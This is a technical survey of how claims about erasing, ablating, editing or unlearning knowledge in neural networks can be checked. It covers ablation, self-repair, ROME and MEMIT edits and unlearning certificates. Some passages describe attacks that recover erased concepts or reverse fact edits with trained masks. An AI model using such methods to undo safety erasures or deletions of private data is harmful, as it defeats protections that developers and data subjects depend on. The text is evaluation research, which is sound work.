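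A failed attack shows much less than a successful one, for the same reason that failed probes cannot certify erasure. Shi and colleagues write that a failure to recover a concept is "never a certificate that the concept is gone". Their audit has two rules for choosing where to intervene. After one version of ESD was applied, the audit brought back Van Gogh's style in none of the test images under one rule and in 12% under the other, while Concept Inversion brought it back in every test image.

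An attack's success rate also depends on the effort put into it. One of their comparison attacks tries different settings of the image sampler. On the same erased models, it succeeded 4% of the time with a single setting and 39% of the time with the best of 24. Success rates for the same attack can also differ between studies. For nudity erased by ESD, Zhang and colleagues measured 73% under UnlearnDiffAtk, while Miksa and colleagues measured 43%.

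A useful report would therefore give a separate success rate for each type of attack, along with the number of tries, the computation, the detector and the access the attacker needs. A company that offers its generator only through a text box can reasonably care most about prompt attacks, where AdvUnlearn does well. If the company publishes the weights, users can also run Concept Inversion, and the 66% becomes the more relevant figure. That figure comes from one known attack, and a better attack could succeed more often.

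## Ablation and components that compensate

Shi and colleagues had to add directions to an image generator to make it draw cats again after erasure, but language models can recover part of a removed behaviour on their own. When a researcher ablates one component, later components often change their output, and the model's answers get worse by less than expected.

An ablation report can therefore run together three claims that need different evidence:

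- The tool replaced the component's output. Anyone with the model can confirm this in one forward pass (a single run on one input) by reading the numbers at that point.
- The behaviour weakened on the tested inputs. Rerunning those inputs with and without the ablation confirms this.
- The model depended on the component, or has now lost the ability. Neither check shows this.

Suppose a primary component adds 3 points to the score of the right answer. A backup adds nothing while the primary is present and 2 points once the primary is removed.

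| Removed | Primary adds | Backup adds | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 | |
| Primary | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Backup | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Someone who removed only the primary might conclude that it supplies a third of the score, although it normally supplies all of it. Someone who removed only the backup would conclude that it does nothing. The drops in the score from these two separate removals add up to 1, but removing both components together lowers the score by 3. A developer who ablated the primary to disable the behaviour would leave two thirds of it in place.

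### How researchers found the backups

In a transformer, attention heads copy information between positions in the text, and MLPs (small networks) process each position separately. Both add their outputs to a running total, from which the model computes its logits. A component's direct effect is how much its output adds to the logit of a given word. The total effect of ablating the component also depends on how the outputs of later components change in response.

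Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes a sentence that mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", and they measured the margin, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Three heads, which they called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. When Wang and colleagues knocked out these heads, others that normally did little of this copying took it over. The team called those backup name movers, and also found negative name movers, which lower the correct name's score.

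Measurements in *Conditional Co-Ablation* by Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) show how closely these heads resemble the example. The intact model's margin was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Even without all 11 heads, about half the margin remained, so other components must contribute too.

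One early explanation for compensation was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and might lead it to develop backup components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed that dropout isn't necessary by finding compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that DeepMind had trained without it. They ablated whole layers on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated a layer in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

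McGrath and colleagues also described two ways in which removing a component could leave the model's output unchanged. In erasure, a later component always cancels the first one's output, so removing the first component also removes the cancellation. In self-repair, a later component adds nothing until the first one is removed, then supplies the missing amount. They saw signs of both in Chinchilla. After a removal, a later attention layer increased its contribution, and late MLPs that had been lowering the top word's logit lowered it less.

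Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on general text. They measured repair, under either mechanism, by subtracting the fall in the logit from the head's direct effect. In the example above, the primary's direct effect is 3 points and the score falls by 1, so the repair is 2. An auditor can therefore detect compensation without knowing where it comes from, at least for components that act directly on the output. The method reveals little about early components, which mostly work through later ones.

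The amount of repair varied widely from word to word, even for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. Part of the repair happened because the model divides its running total by a measure of the total's size before computing logits. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough guide, that this made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

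### Removing a component by degrees

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that seem to switch on after an ablation were already opposing the ablated component in the intact model, and that the ablation only releases that opposition.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, they identified a core of one or two neurons. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement lowered the margin between the right and wrong verdicts by 53% to 57%.

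Instead of deleting the core, they moved it in steps. Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement, $a'$ its activation on the partner and $m$ the midpoint between them. They set the activation to

$$a_\lambda = m + \frac{\lambda}{2}(a - a').$$

The dose $\lambda$ is 1 in normal operation. At 0 the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at −1 it has the partner's value. At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues also gave a later component its partner value, computed in the similarly altered network. They measured that component's contribution by how much the margin fell.

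A component that switches on when the core fails should contribute a constant amount near $\lambda = 1$ and change only past some threshold. A component that always responds in proportion should follow a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

Of 81 later components, mostly single neurons, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with a negative slope counterweights. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted line on true statements runs from −1.06 at the normal dose to −0.33 at the neutral dose and +0.40 at full reversal. An ordinary ablation that reached the neutral dose would make this neuron appear to compensate by 0.73, although it would only be opposing the verdict less.

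Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variance at ±½, depending on the model. But the ±½ doses lie between the fitted ones, so many smooth curves would have predicted the responses there well. Ahmad and colleagues report that interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the held-out values better than the fitted lines did. Their evidence supports a gradual response more strongly than an exactly linear one.

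Ahmad and colleagues also studied only components chosen because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, and only on one task in these four models. They acknowledge that they have not ruled out that a component with almost no slope in normal operation could still activate under ablation.

Independent evidence suggests that standing opposition is common. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the running total on ordinary text, with no ablation. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (0 would mean unrelated directions). When the researchers scaled one layer's contribution between zero and double its normal size in Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer's opposition changed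 almost linearly.

This supports Ahmad and colleagues only in a general way. Patrawala and colleagues found opposition between adjacent layers, whereas the Gemma counterweight is five layers after the nearer of its two core neurons. They also found no such pattern in GPT-2, the model with the best-known backup components.

### Measuring importance after a removal

Gong and colleagues address a practical problem: given a set $S$ of primary components, which others become important once $S$ is gone? Their method, CoAx, ablates each candidate $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once with $S$ removed, and ranks candidates by the growth in their effect:

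$$\mathrm{growth}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ ablated after } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ ablated alone}).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the average squared change in the logits, with more weight on words to which the model assigns higher probability, so the method doesn't require the right answer. In the worked example, the backup's effect on the score grows from 0 to 2.

Measuring one component at a time in the intact model provably can't always find a backup. A perfectly dormant backup and a component that never does anything can have the same activations and gradients, and ablating either one alone can have no effect, so telling them apart requires removing the primary component that the backup would replace.

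Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small and ranked the other 141 heads. CoAx distinguished the eight documented backups from the rest with an AUROC of 0.941. Ranking heads by their ordinary ablation effect gave 0.603, the best of three gradient-based methods on the intact model gave 0.665, and measuring effects after the removal without subtracting the earlier effect gave 0.758. Two other measures on the intact model did about as well as CoAx. Ranking heads by how strongly their output size correlates with that of the name movers gave 0.93, and ranking them by how much they attend to the correct name gave 0.96. Gong and colleagues also searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for ones whose removal did similar damage. Removing these instead of the name movers gave an AUROC of about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed, not just on how badly the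 model is disrupted.

To test whether the eight backups caused the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs, which kept them from compensating. The margin fell by a further 0.57.

Despite the high AUROC, only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were documented backups. The evidence from other models is weaker. Gong and colleagues removed heads that continue repeated sequences in eight other models, then removed ten more heads chosen by CoAx. In every model, this did more damage than removing ten random heads. But AtP*, a gradient method that uses only the intact model, did slightly better than CoAx on average.

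### Dormant backups or standing opposition

Gong and colleagues describe dormant backups that an ablation activates, while Ahmad and colleagues deny that anything needs to switch on. The worked example fits both descriptions. Let $p$ be the share of the primary's output that remains. A backup that always adds $2 - 2p$ contributes 0 normally, 1 when half the primary's output is removed and 2 when all of it is removed. A backup with a threshold might contribute 0, 0 and 2 in the same three cases. Both contribute the same amount after complete removal, so only partial removal can distinguish them.

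Gong and colleagues ran such a test on GPT-2 small, scaling down the three name movers in steps of a quarter. At each step they measured the average extra loss from ablating a documented backup:

| Share of name movers' output removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss from ablating a backup | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

This is an almost perfectly straight line that doesn't start at zero. It fits the account of Ahmad and colleagues better than it fits the word "dormant", although an average over eight heads could hide individual heads that turn on abruptly at different points.

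Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small, gradually varying two of the name movers and measuring ten heads in later layers. Seven responded linearly, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope by far, −0.89, belonged to a negative name mover that other researchers had identified as suppressing the model's current prediction. The steepest slope among the backup heads was −0.13.

The two teams' results differ for one head, the seventh in the eleventh layer, which Gong and colleagues present as an example of a dormant backup. Its direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found a slope of −0.012 for this head, with a standard error of 0.007, too small to distinguish from zero, though all ten heads had reliable slopes under a second way of setting the reference. The teams displaced different sets of name movers, by different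 amounts, and measured different quantities, so the difference doesn't show that either team is wrong. A useful next experiment would apply both measures to this head at the same series of doses.

The dispute matters for auditing because a standing response could be found before anyone removes anything. Ahmad and colleagues used only the model's weights to compare the direction in which the core writes with the directions that later components read. In each of the four models, this alignment predicted the ranking of slope sizes fairly well (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), but it doesn't predict whether a component opposes or reinforces the core. Gong and colleagues' proof doesn't rule out this method, because the proof concerns information about one component at a time and the method compares two.

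### The replacement value is part of the claim

"Removing" a component means putting something else in its place. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones, and later components treat higher values as a sign of truth. The three common replacements then do different things:

- Zero ablation sets the neuron to 0, which is further from the midpoint of 4 than any real activation. Every statement now looks emphatically false to later components. The dose is −4 for true statements and +4 for false ones.
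- Mean ablation over equal numbers of true and false statements sets it to 4, which favours neither answer.
- Resample ablation copies the activation from another statement. If that statement has the same truth value, nothing changes. Otherwise, the neuron gives the opposite signal.

Mean ablation is neutral on average for a balanced set, but in real data a pair's two activations can be close together, and then even a small distance from their midpoint is a large dose. Ahmad and colleagues found that the dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of sentence pairs with one of GPT-2's name movers and for 8% with another.

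Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on a head's usual average output. They averaged over sentences with three different names, because an average over their original sentences would have kept the clue that one name appears twice.

The choice of ablation can even change the direction of the result. Rushing and Nanda found a head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, that supported the correct word, yet zero-ablating the head could raise that word's logit. The head was in the last attention layer, so only the final rescaling could have caused the increase.

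The replacement value also affects the search for backups. These are the AUROCs that Gong and colleagues measured with four replacements, the last being random noise with the same mean and spread as the head's normal output:

| Ranking method | Zero | Mean | Resample | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ablation effect | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
| CoAx | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

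CoAx is fairly stable, but the ordinary ranking changes considerably. A claim that someone else can check must therefore state the replacement, for example: "Setting these three heads to zero lowered the average margin from 2.57 to 2.29 on these prompts." If the replacement is an average or a resampled value, the witness must also include the inputs used to produce that value.

### What would show that no backup exists

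The claim that a component has a backup can be checked once the backup is identified. A checker removes the primary component alone, the backup alone, and then both together, and compares how much performance drops in each case. The claim that no backup exists is universal, like "no probe can recover the concept", because it covers every set of other components.

Testing the other components one at a time is not enough. If the example had two spares, each able to supply the missing 2 points alone, then removing one spare after the primary would lose no points, because the other would supply them. Both spares would have a growth score of zero, and CoAx would miss them. Only removing both spares together with the primary would reveal them.

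The number of sets to test grows quickly with the size of the set. On one GPU, Gong and colleagues' full scan of GPT-2 small took 5.7 seconds for about 290 ablation settings on 48 prompts, or about a fiftieth of a second per setting. At that speed, testing all 457,310 sets of three among the 141 other heads would take two and a half hours. Eight backups have been documented, and testing all of the roughly 3.2 trillion sets of eight would take about 2,000 years. Larger models have more heads, and a backup could also consist of neurons.

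If removing more components could never raise the score, one test could rule out many sets of heads as backups. For example, if removing the primary and 50 other heads lowered the score no more than removing the primary alone, no subset of those 50 could be a backup. But removing the negative name movers raises the score, which could hide the loss of a backup.

A short witness would therefore need a theorem that bounds how much the remaining components can contribute, whichever components are removed. No such theorem is known for language models in general, and the proofs about ablated models in a later section cover only specific ablations.

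Rushing and Nanda's subtraction can check a narrower claim with less computation. An auditor runs the model twice on each input, with and without the component, and compares every later component's direct effect. If none has changed, and the rescaling hasn't either, nothing compensated in the final score. This result applies only to the inputs and replacement value tested, and the check can miss components that were already performing the same function in parallel, since they don't need to change. Extending the result to new inputs from the same source requires statistical guarantees. To claim that the model has lost the ability, a developer would also have to consider other kinds of prompts, on which different heads may perform the task.

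## Rewriting a fact with ROME and MEMIT

ROME and MEMIT can make a language model complete a sentence such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Paris" instead of "Seattle". Both are locate-then-edit methods. Their designers first found where the network seems to recall such facts, and the methods change the weights there. The weight change can be checked exactly with very little compute, but passing this check implies little about what the model will answer.

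### From a subject to a new answer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed ROME (rank-one model editing). To locate facts, they used activation patching on prompts that GPT-2 XL answered correctly, corrupting each prompt by adding noise to the subject's name. The noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in a middle layer, at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect passed through the MLPs.

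Each MLP ends by multiplying a vector by a matrix $W$. ROME treats this matrix as a lookup table. The vector going in is a key that stands for the subject, and the vector coming out is a value that carries what the model recalls about it. An edit takes three steps:

1. **Key.** ROME runs the model on short random texts that end with the subject's name, and averages the vectors that reach $W$ at the name's last token. The average is $k$.
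2. **Value.** With the weights unchanged, ROME replaces the matrix's output at that position with a trial vector and adjusts it by gradient descent until the model gives the new answer. A second term in the loss keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original. The result is $v$.
3. **Weights.** ROME changes $W$ so that it maps $k$ to $v$, with as little total change as possible to its output for other keys:

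$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia. The change is called "rank one" because it is a column multiplied by a row. The edit takes about two seconds on one GPU.

Multiplying both sides by $k$ shows why the formula works. The row times $k$ cancels the denominator, leaving $Wk + (v - Wk) = v$.

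For a small example, let $W$ and $C$ both be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, $k = (1, 1)$ and $v = (3, 1)$. The old output is $Wk = (1, 1)$, so the requested change is $(2, 0)$, and

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \frac12\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The new matrix sends $(1, 1)$ to $(3, 1)$, as required. It leaves the output for the key $(1, -1)$ unchanged but moves the output for $(1, 0)$ from $(1, 0)$ to $(2, 0)$, which is half of the requested change. A subject whose key resembles the edited subject's key therefore also receives part of the edit.

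### What the equation certifies

Anyone who has $\hat W$, $k$ and $v$ can check that $\hat W k = v$ with one matrix-vector product. For GPT-2 XL, this takes about ten million multiplications, which run in a tiny fraction of a second. An auditor who also has the original model can subtract the old weights from the new ones and confirm that only one matrix changed and that the change has rank one. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this rank-one pattern to identify the edited layer.

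The formula guarantees the equation, so the check can only catch a bug or a rounding problem, much like training a linear probe on the data used to fit LEACE. The equation would hold just as well if $v$ were random or made the model write gibberish. The key is also an average over artificial texts, and the same name in a new sentence produces a somewhat different vector.

MEMIT satisfies this equation only approximately. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presents it as a method for inserting thousands of facts at once. It finds a target vector for each fact, much as ROME does, and spreads the changes over several layers (six in GPT-J). At each layer it minimises the sum of squared errors on the new facts and on a large sample of old keys. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes this as replacing ROME's equality constraint with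 a least-squares objective.

In the small example, if $C$ also sets the weight on the old keys, MEMIT's formula for one layer produces two thirds of the requested change, so the checker would find an output of about $(2.33, 1)$ instead of $(3, 1)$. It could measure the shortfall exactly, but no theorem establishes how large a shortfall can be before the model's answer changes.

### Efficacy and the editor's objective

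Researchers usually measure whether an edit worked by its efficacy, the share of edits after which the new answer $o^*$ is more probable than the old answer $o$ on the edit prompt $p$:

$$P(o^* \mid p) > P(o \mid p).$$

ROME has already optimised almost the same quantity that the score measures. It chose $v$ to minimise the average of $-\log P(o^* \mid x_j + p)$ over random prefixes $x_j$, so the objective and the score use the same prompt, the same answer and the same model's probabilities. The score differs because it omits the prefixes, compares the new answer with the old one, and uses the edited weights instead of a substituted vector.

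ROME stops optimising $v$ early if the loss falls to 0.05. The second term of the loss can't be negative, so the new answer then has a probability of at least $e^{-0.05} \approx 95\%$, as a geometric mean over the prefixed prompts. That leaves very little probability for the old answer. If the edited matrix reproduces $v$ accurately, the edit is almost certain to count as a success, so efficacy is close to a pure self-report.

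ROME's efficacy was 100.0% on 7,500 edits of GPT-2 XL, compared with 22.2% for the unedited model. But much worse edits can score almost as well. In the same comparison, a method that trains a second network to predict weight changes reached 99.9%, yet the edited model assigned the right answer the higher probability for similar, unedited subjects only 6.9% of the time. When Meng and colleagues made 10,000 edits to GPT-J by fine-tuning, efficacy was 99.4%, but the model could no longer write fluent text.

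They called the probability comparison a superficial test, and they also tested rephrased prompts and prompts about similar subjects. After ROME's edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edits. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable on 88.6% of rephrased prompts, and the right answer was more probable for similar subjects 73.7% of the time, down from 83.5%.

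These tests are held out, because the editor did not optimise on their prompts. However, the same new answer is correct for every rephrased prompt, so a model that had only learned to write "Paris" after any question about the Space Needle would pass them all.

### Answers the model writes itself

Many answers are several tokens long, so the scoring method matters. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that under teacher forcing, the evaluator gives the model both the question and the correct answer, then reads its predictions for all the answer tokens from a single pass. The model therefore predicts each token after seeing the correct earlier ones.

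Suppose the answer has three tokens, and the model gets only the first one wrong when it is given the correct preceding tokens at each step. It scores two out of three. When it has to write the answer itself, it starts with the wrong token and may never reach the right answer.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the two procedures with everything else held fixed. Every editing method scored lower when the model had to generate its own tokens, and the weaker methods' scores dropped further.

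Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025), in *ThinkEval*, also counted how often the old fact still appeared in generated answers. On 24 direct questions to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit, a successor to MEMIT, had an efficacy of 95.8%, but the old answer still appeared, on average, 41% as often as before the edits. For MEMIT, the corresponding figures were 79.2% and 43%. The two measures don't strictly conflict, because a generated answer can mention both the old fact and the new one, but a user would see the old fact far more often than one would expect from the efficacy score.

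### Negated prompts and true-or-false questions

A simple way to test for a learned reflex is to ask a question to which the new answer is wrong. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* with nine locate-then-edit methods, which were MEMIT and eight later ones, but not ROME. They made 2,000 edits on each of four datasets, using two models. One edit changed the mother language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. They then tested the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", which the model should no longer complete with "English". They also asked the model whether the statement "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" was true or false.

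MEMIT's results are typical of the nine. The first two columns of figures count exact matches with the new answer.

| Dataset and model | New answer after "is" (%) | New answer after "is not" (%) | Statement judged true (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact, Llama 3 | 98.2 | 69.4 | 64.6 |
| Multi-CounterFact, Qwen2.5 | 93.4 | 72.2 | 37.3 |
| ZsRE, Llama 3 | 95.5 | 87.0 | 64.4 |
| ZsRE, Qwen2.5 | 96.5 | 88.5 | 48.8 |
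| MQuAKE, Llama 3 | 96.7 | 60.0 | 32.8 |
| MQuAKE, Qwen2.5 | 69.9 | 45.6 | 14.9 |
| Wiki-CounterFact, Llama 3 | 77.5 | 6.2 | 60.9 |
| Wiki-CounterFact, Qwen2.5 | 58.0 | 14.8 | 13.6 |

Depending on the method, Llama 3 completed 67% to 77% of negated prompts with the new answer on Multi-CounterFact, 83% to 89% on ZsRE and 52% to 65% on MQuAKE. On Wiki-CounterFact, no method exceeded 15% with either model, so Liu and colleagues overstate the exact-match results when they write that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. But Llama 3 ranked the new answer above the old one on 76% to 81% of that dataset's negated prompts.

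They also reversed the experiment by giving the editor the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English" and then testing the plain prompt. With MEMIT and Llama 3, the model produced the denied answer 81.5% of the time on Multi-CounterFact.

Liu and colleagues suspect that edits exploit meaningless shortcuts in the network, as adversarial attacks on image classifiers do, but the design of the methods suggests a simpler explanation. A language model processes text from left to right, so it computes the key at "Darrieux" before it reaches "is" or "is not". The edited matrices therefore write the same vectors there in both cases, and only later computation can depend on the "not". The editor optimised the vector on prompts where the new answer was always right, so the objective did not penalise "English" after a negation.

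The negation results lack a baseline from the unedited models. Darrieux's mother language is in reality not English, so an unedited model might complete the negated prompt in the same way. In ZsRE the new answers are true facts, and the models may have learned some of them before the edits. Unedited models seem unlikely to pick the exact target answer 70% or 80% of the time, but the tables don't show how much of that figure the edits caused.

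The true-or-false test handles this better, because Liu and colleagues dropped statements the model had judged true both before and after the edit. On MQuAKE, Llama 3 completed the sentence with the new answer after 96.7% of the edits, but it judged the corresponding statement true in only about a third of the cases counted.

An edited model can also still reach the old answer through related facts. Baser and colleagues used AlphaEdit to change Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny, with 100% efficacy. They had collected 100 chains of questions leading from Harry Potter to Hogwarts, for example by asking for his house (Gryffindor) and then for the school it belongs to. After the edit, 80 of the chains still led to Hogwarts. Across their wider set of facts in Llama-3-8B, ROME leaked the old answer much less than MEMIT (0.134 against 0.550 on their leakage measure). But ROME also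 preserved related facts less well (0.685 against 0.857), so some chains may have broken because the edit damaged an intermediate fact.

### Suppressed or overwritten?

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) asked whether the old fact is still in the network. They trained a mask that sets the weights at fixed positions in the edited matrix to zero. They trained a single mask on 3,000 ROME edits, each with its own edited matrix, and tested it on 1,700 others. For MEMIT, they trained a separate mask for one of the edited layers on 1,000 edits and tested it on another 1,000.

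An edit counted as reversed if the model again found the old answer more probable than the new one. Before masking, this was true of at most 1.7% of ROME edits and 7.2% of MEMIT edits. With the masks, the figures on unseen edits were:

| Model | ROME edits reversed (%) | MEMIT edits reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 82 | 74 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 79 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 68 | 70 |

On GPT-2 XL, the ROME mask deleted 10% of the matrix. Holmov and colleagues also found that, in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2, an edit makes later attention layers contribute far more to the new answer, while the later MLPs behave much as they do for unedited facts. The mask removes most of this extra contribution. They conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without erasing it.

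One reason to doubt this is that the training loss directly rewarded the mask for making old answers more probable than new ones. The positions of the mask's roughly one million zeros could perhaps store something about the 3,000 training facts, so the mask might write old answers back instead of uncovering them. The 83% success rate on the training edits can't rule that out.

The unseen edits answer most of this objection. The mask wasn't trained on the old answers to those 1,700 edits, so it can't have stored that Darrieux's language is French. It could have learned something cruder, such as preferring common answers. The training edits have only 236 different old answers and the test edits 204, all from the same ten relations, so the two sets probably overlap a good deal. But CounterFact, the dataset used here, draws each new answer from other answers to the same relation, so "French"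 is the old answer in some edits and the new one in others. If old and new answers are about equally common, a fixed ranking of answers would be right only about half the time.

Holmov and colleagues also tried the ROME masks on 1,000 edits from ten relations that were absent from the training data. The masks reversed 77% of these edits on GPT-2 XL, which is strong evidence that the old answers came from the network. The evidence is much weaker for Llama 3.2, where the masks reversed 59%.

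The mask may also bias the model slightly towards old answers. In Meng and colleagues' tests, the unedited GPT-2 XL preferred the true answer on about 78% of CounterFact prompts. A mask that perfectly restored the original model should score about the same, but the ROME mask scored 82%. The two samples contain different facts, which may explain the gap. Running the unedited model on the same 1,700 prompts, with and without the mask, would show whether the mask adds a bias.

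Suppression seems the better description of what happens to the network as a whole. In ROME's case, the equation $\hat Wk = v$ means that one lookup in one layer no longer returns its old output. But enough information remains, in other layers or in the rest of the edited matrix, to produce the old answer when the edit's signal is weaker. Language models show similar redundancy when later components compensate for an ablation.

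Holmov and colleagues also claim that edits need the weights the mask targets. When they kept the mask active while ROME made new edits, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. The weights matter, but more than a third of the edits still worked. Testing a random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from these particular weights.

### If only the outputs matter

A defender of these methods can reply that an edit only has to change the model's outputs. Meng and colleagues evaluate MEMIT only by those outputs, and one use they propose is keeping a search model up to date. People using that search model will never apply a mask to its weights, so it makes no difference to them whether the old fact is suppressed or erased.

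If we accept this reply, the mask results no longer count against the edit, but the failures on negated prompts, true-or-false questions and chains of questions still do, because those are outputs too. We can then make only a narrow claim, such as "On these 200 prompts, the edited model writes the new answer." Anyone with the model and the prompts can check this by having the model generate answers. To support the broader claim that the model has learned a new fact, the test prompts would also have to include some for which the new answer is wrong and questions that depend on the fact indirectly.

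The reply doesn't help a company that uses an edit to delete a private address from a model it publishes. Training the ROME mask took about 40 GPU-hours, and the mask then worked on edits outside its training set. The reply also doesn't defend an inference in the original ROME paper, where Meng and colleagues took the success of their edits as confirmation that the middle MLPs store facts. An edit that overrides the recall of a fact could succeed at a layer that doesn't store it.

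A list of passed prompts applies only to the exact weights tested. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited models and then fine-tuned them on unrelated commonsense questions. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, the edit success rate fell from 96.6% to 66.5% with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. For 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, it fell from 93.2% to 50.5%. The size of the drop varied a lot, and full fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL left its MEMIT edits intact, so a developer would need to rerun the prompts after each round of training.

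## Unlearning measured against a retrained model

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain examples, the forget set, had never been in its training data. The rest of the training data is the retain set. In fact editing, the model should give a specified new answer after the edit. Unlearning has no such target, so researchers compare the unlearned model with a retrained reference, a model trained only on the retain set.

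Companies rarely have a retrained model to compare against, because retraining a large model is expensive and deletion requests keep arriving. Gulati and Wunder (2026) point out in *Deletion You Can Check* that a company that did retrain could release the new model and would not need unlearning. Researchers therefore retrain small models as references and use them to test the scores that others must rely on when they have no retrained model.

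Retraining also doesn't give a unique answer, because two training runs on the same data produce different models. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026) therefore retrains under several random seeds, both with and without the deleted period. It then compares the gap between the two groups' average losses on the deleted data with the spread of losses within each group.

### A certificate on trial

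Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, designed a certificate for unlearning and applied it to models whose history they knew. They invented facts that no model could have seen before and taught each model eight, four to forget and four to retain. They used nine small language models from five families, with five random seeds each, which gives 45 cells. In each cell they repeated the training without the four forget facts to get a retrained reference. The facts to retain rule out the trivial solution of going back to the original model, which would erase them too.

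Up to five unlearning methods, each with four settings, then produced 16 or 20 candidate models per cell, 820 in total.

Yang and Yeung measured a model's knowledge of a fact by the loss $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer. The loss is in nats, and a loss one nat lower means the answer is $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable.

A common test of unlearning compares a candidate with the retrained model on the phrasings used in training. Some candidates did well on this test, but on new phrasings of the same facts their loss averaged 2.82 nats below the level for facts they had never learned, a factor of about 17 in probability. Much of the information that was supposed to be removed therefore remained. The methods that train against a loss mostly suppressed only the phrasings in that loss, and a test on new phrasings excluded 77% to 87% of their candidates.

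### A test that could reject nothing

The test on new phrasings, which Yang and Yeung call a screen, uses probes made of extra invented facts that no model ever learned. The screen computes the difference between the candidate's loss and the original model's loss on each forget fact and each probe. If the candidate has retained nothing, the differences should look alike for both groups. The screen excludes a candidate if its differences are significantly lower for the forget facts than for the probes.

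"Significantly" here refers to a rank test. Suppose there are $m$ forget facts and $n$ probes, and the evaluator sorts all $m+n$ differences from lowest to highest. If the candidate treats both groups alike, the forget facts are equally likely to occupy any $m$ of the $m+n$ positions. The strongest possible evidence of retained knowledge is that they occupy the $m$ lowest, which happens by chance with probability

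$$\frac{1}{\binom{m+n}{m}}.$$

No result can give a smaller p-value than this, however well the candidate remembers the facts.

Each cell has $K$ candidates, and testing many candidates makes false alarms more likely. Yang and Yeung used Holm's correction, under which the smallest p-value in the cell must be at most $\alpha/K$ before the test can reject anything. Combining the two conditions gives

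$$\binom{m+n}{m} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha}.$$

With 20 candidates and $\alpha = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 400. With four forget facts and four probes, the left-hand side is only 70, so even a candidate that remembered all four facts perfectly would have passed, and the screen excluded none of the 820 candidates. With 16 probes, the left-hand side is 4,845, and the screen excluded 498 candidates.

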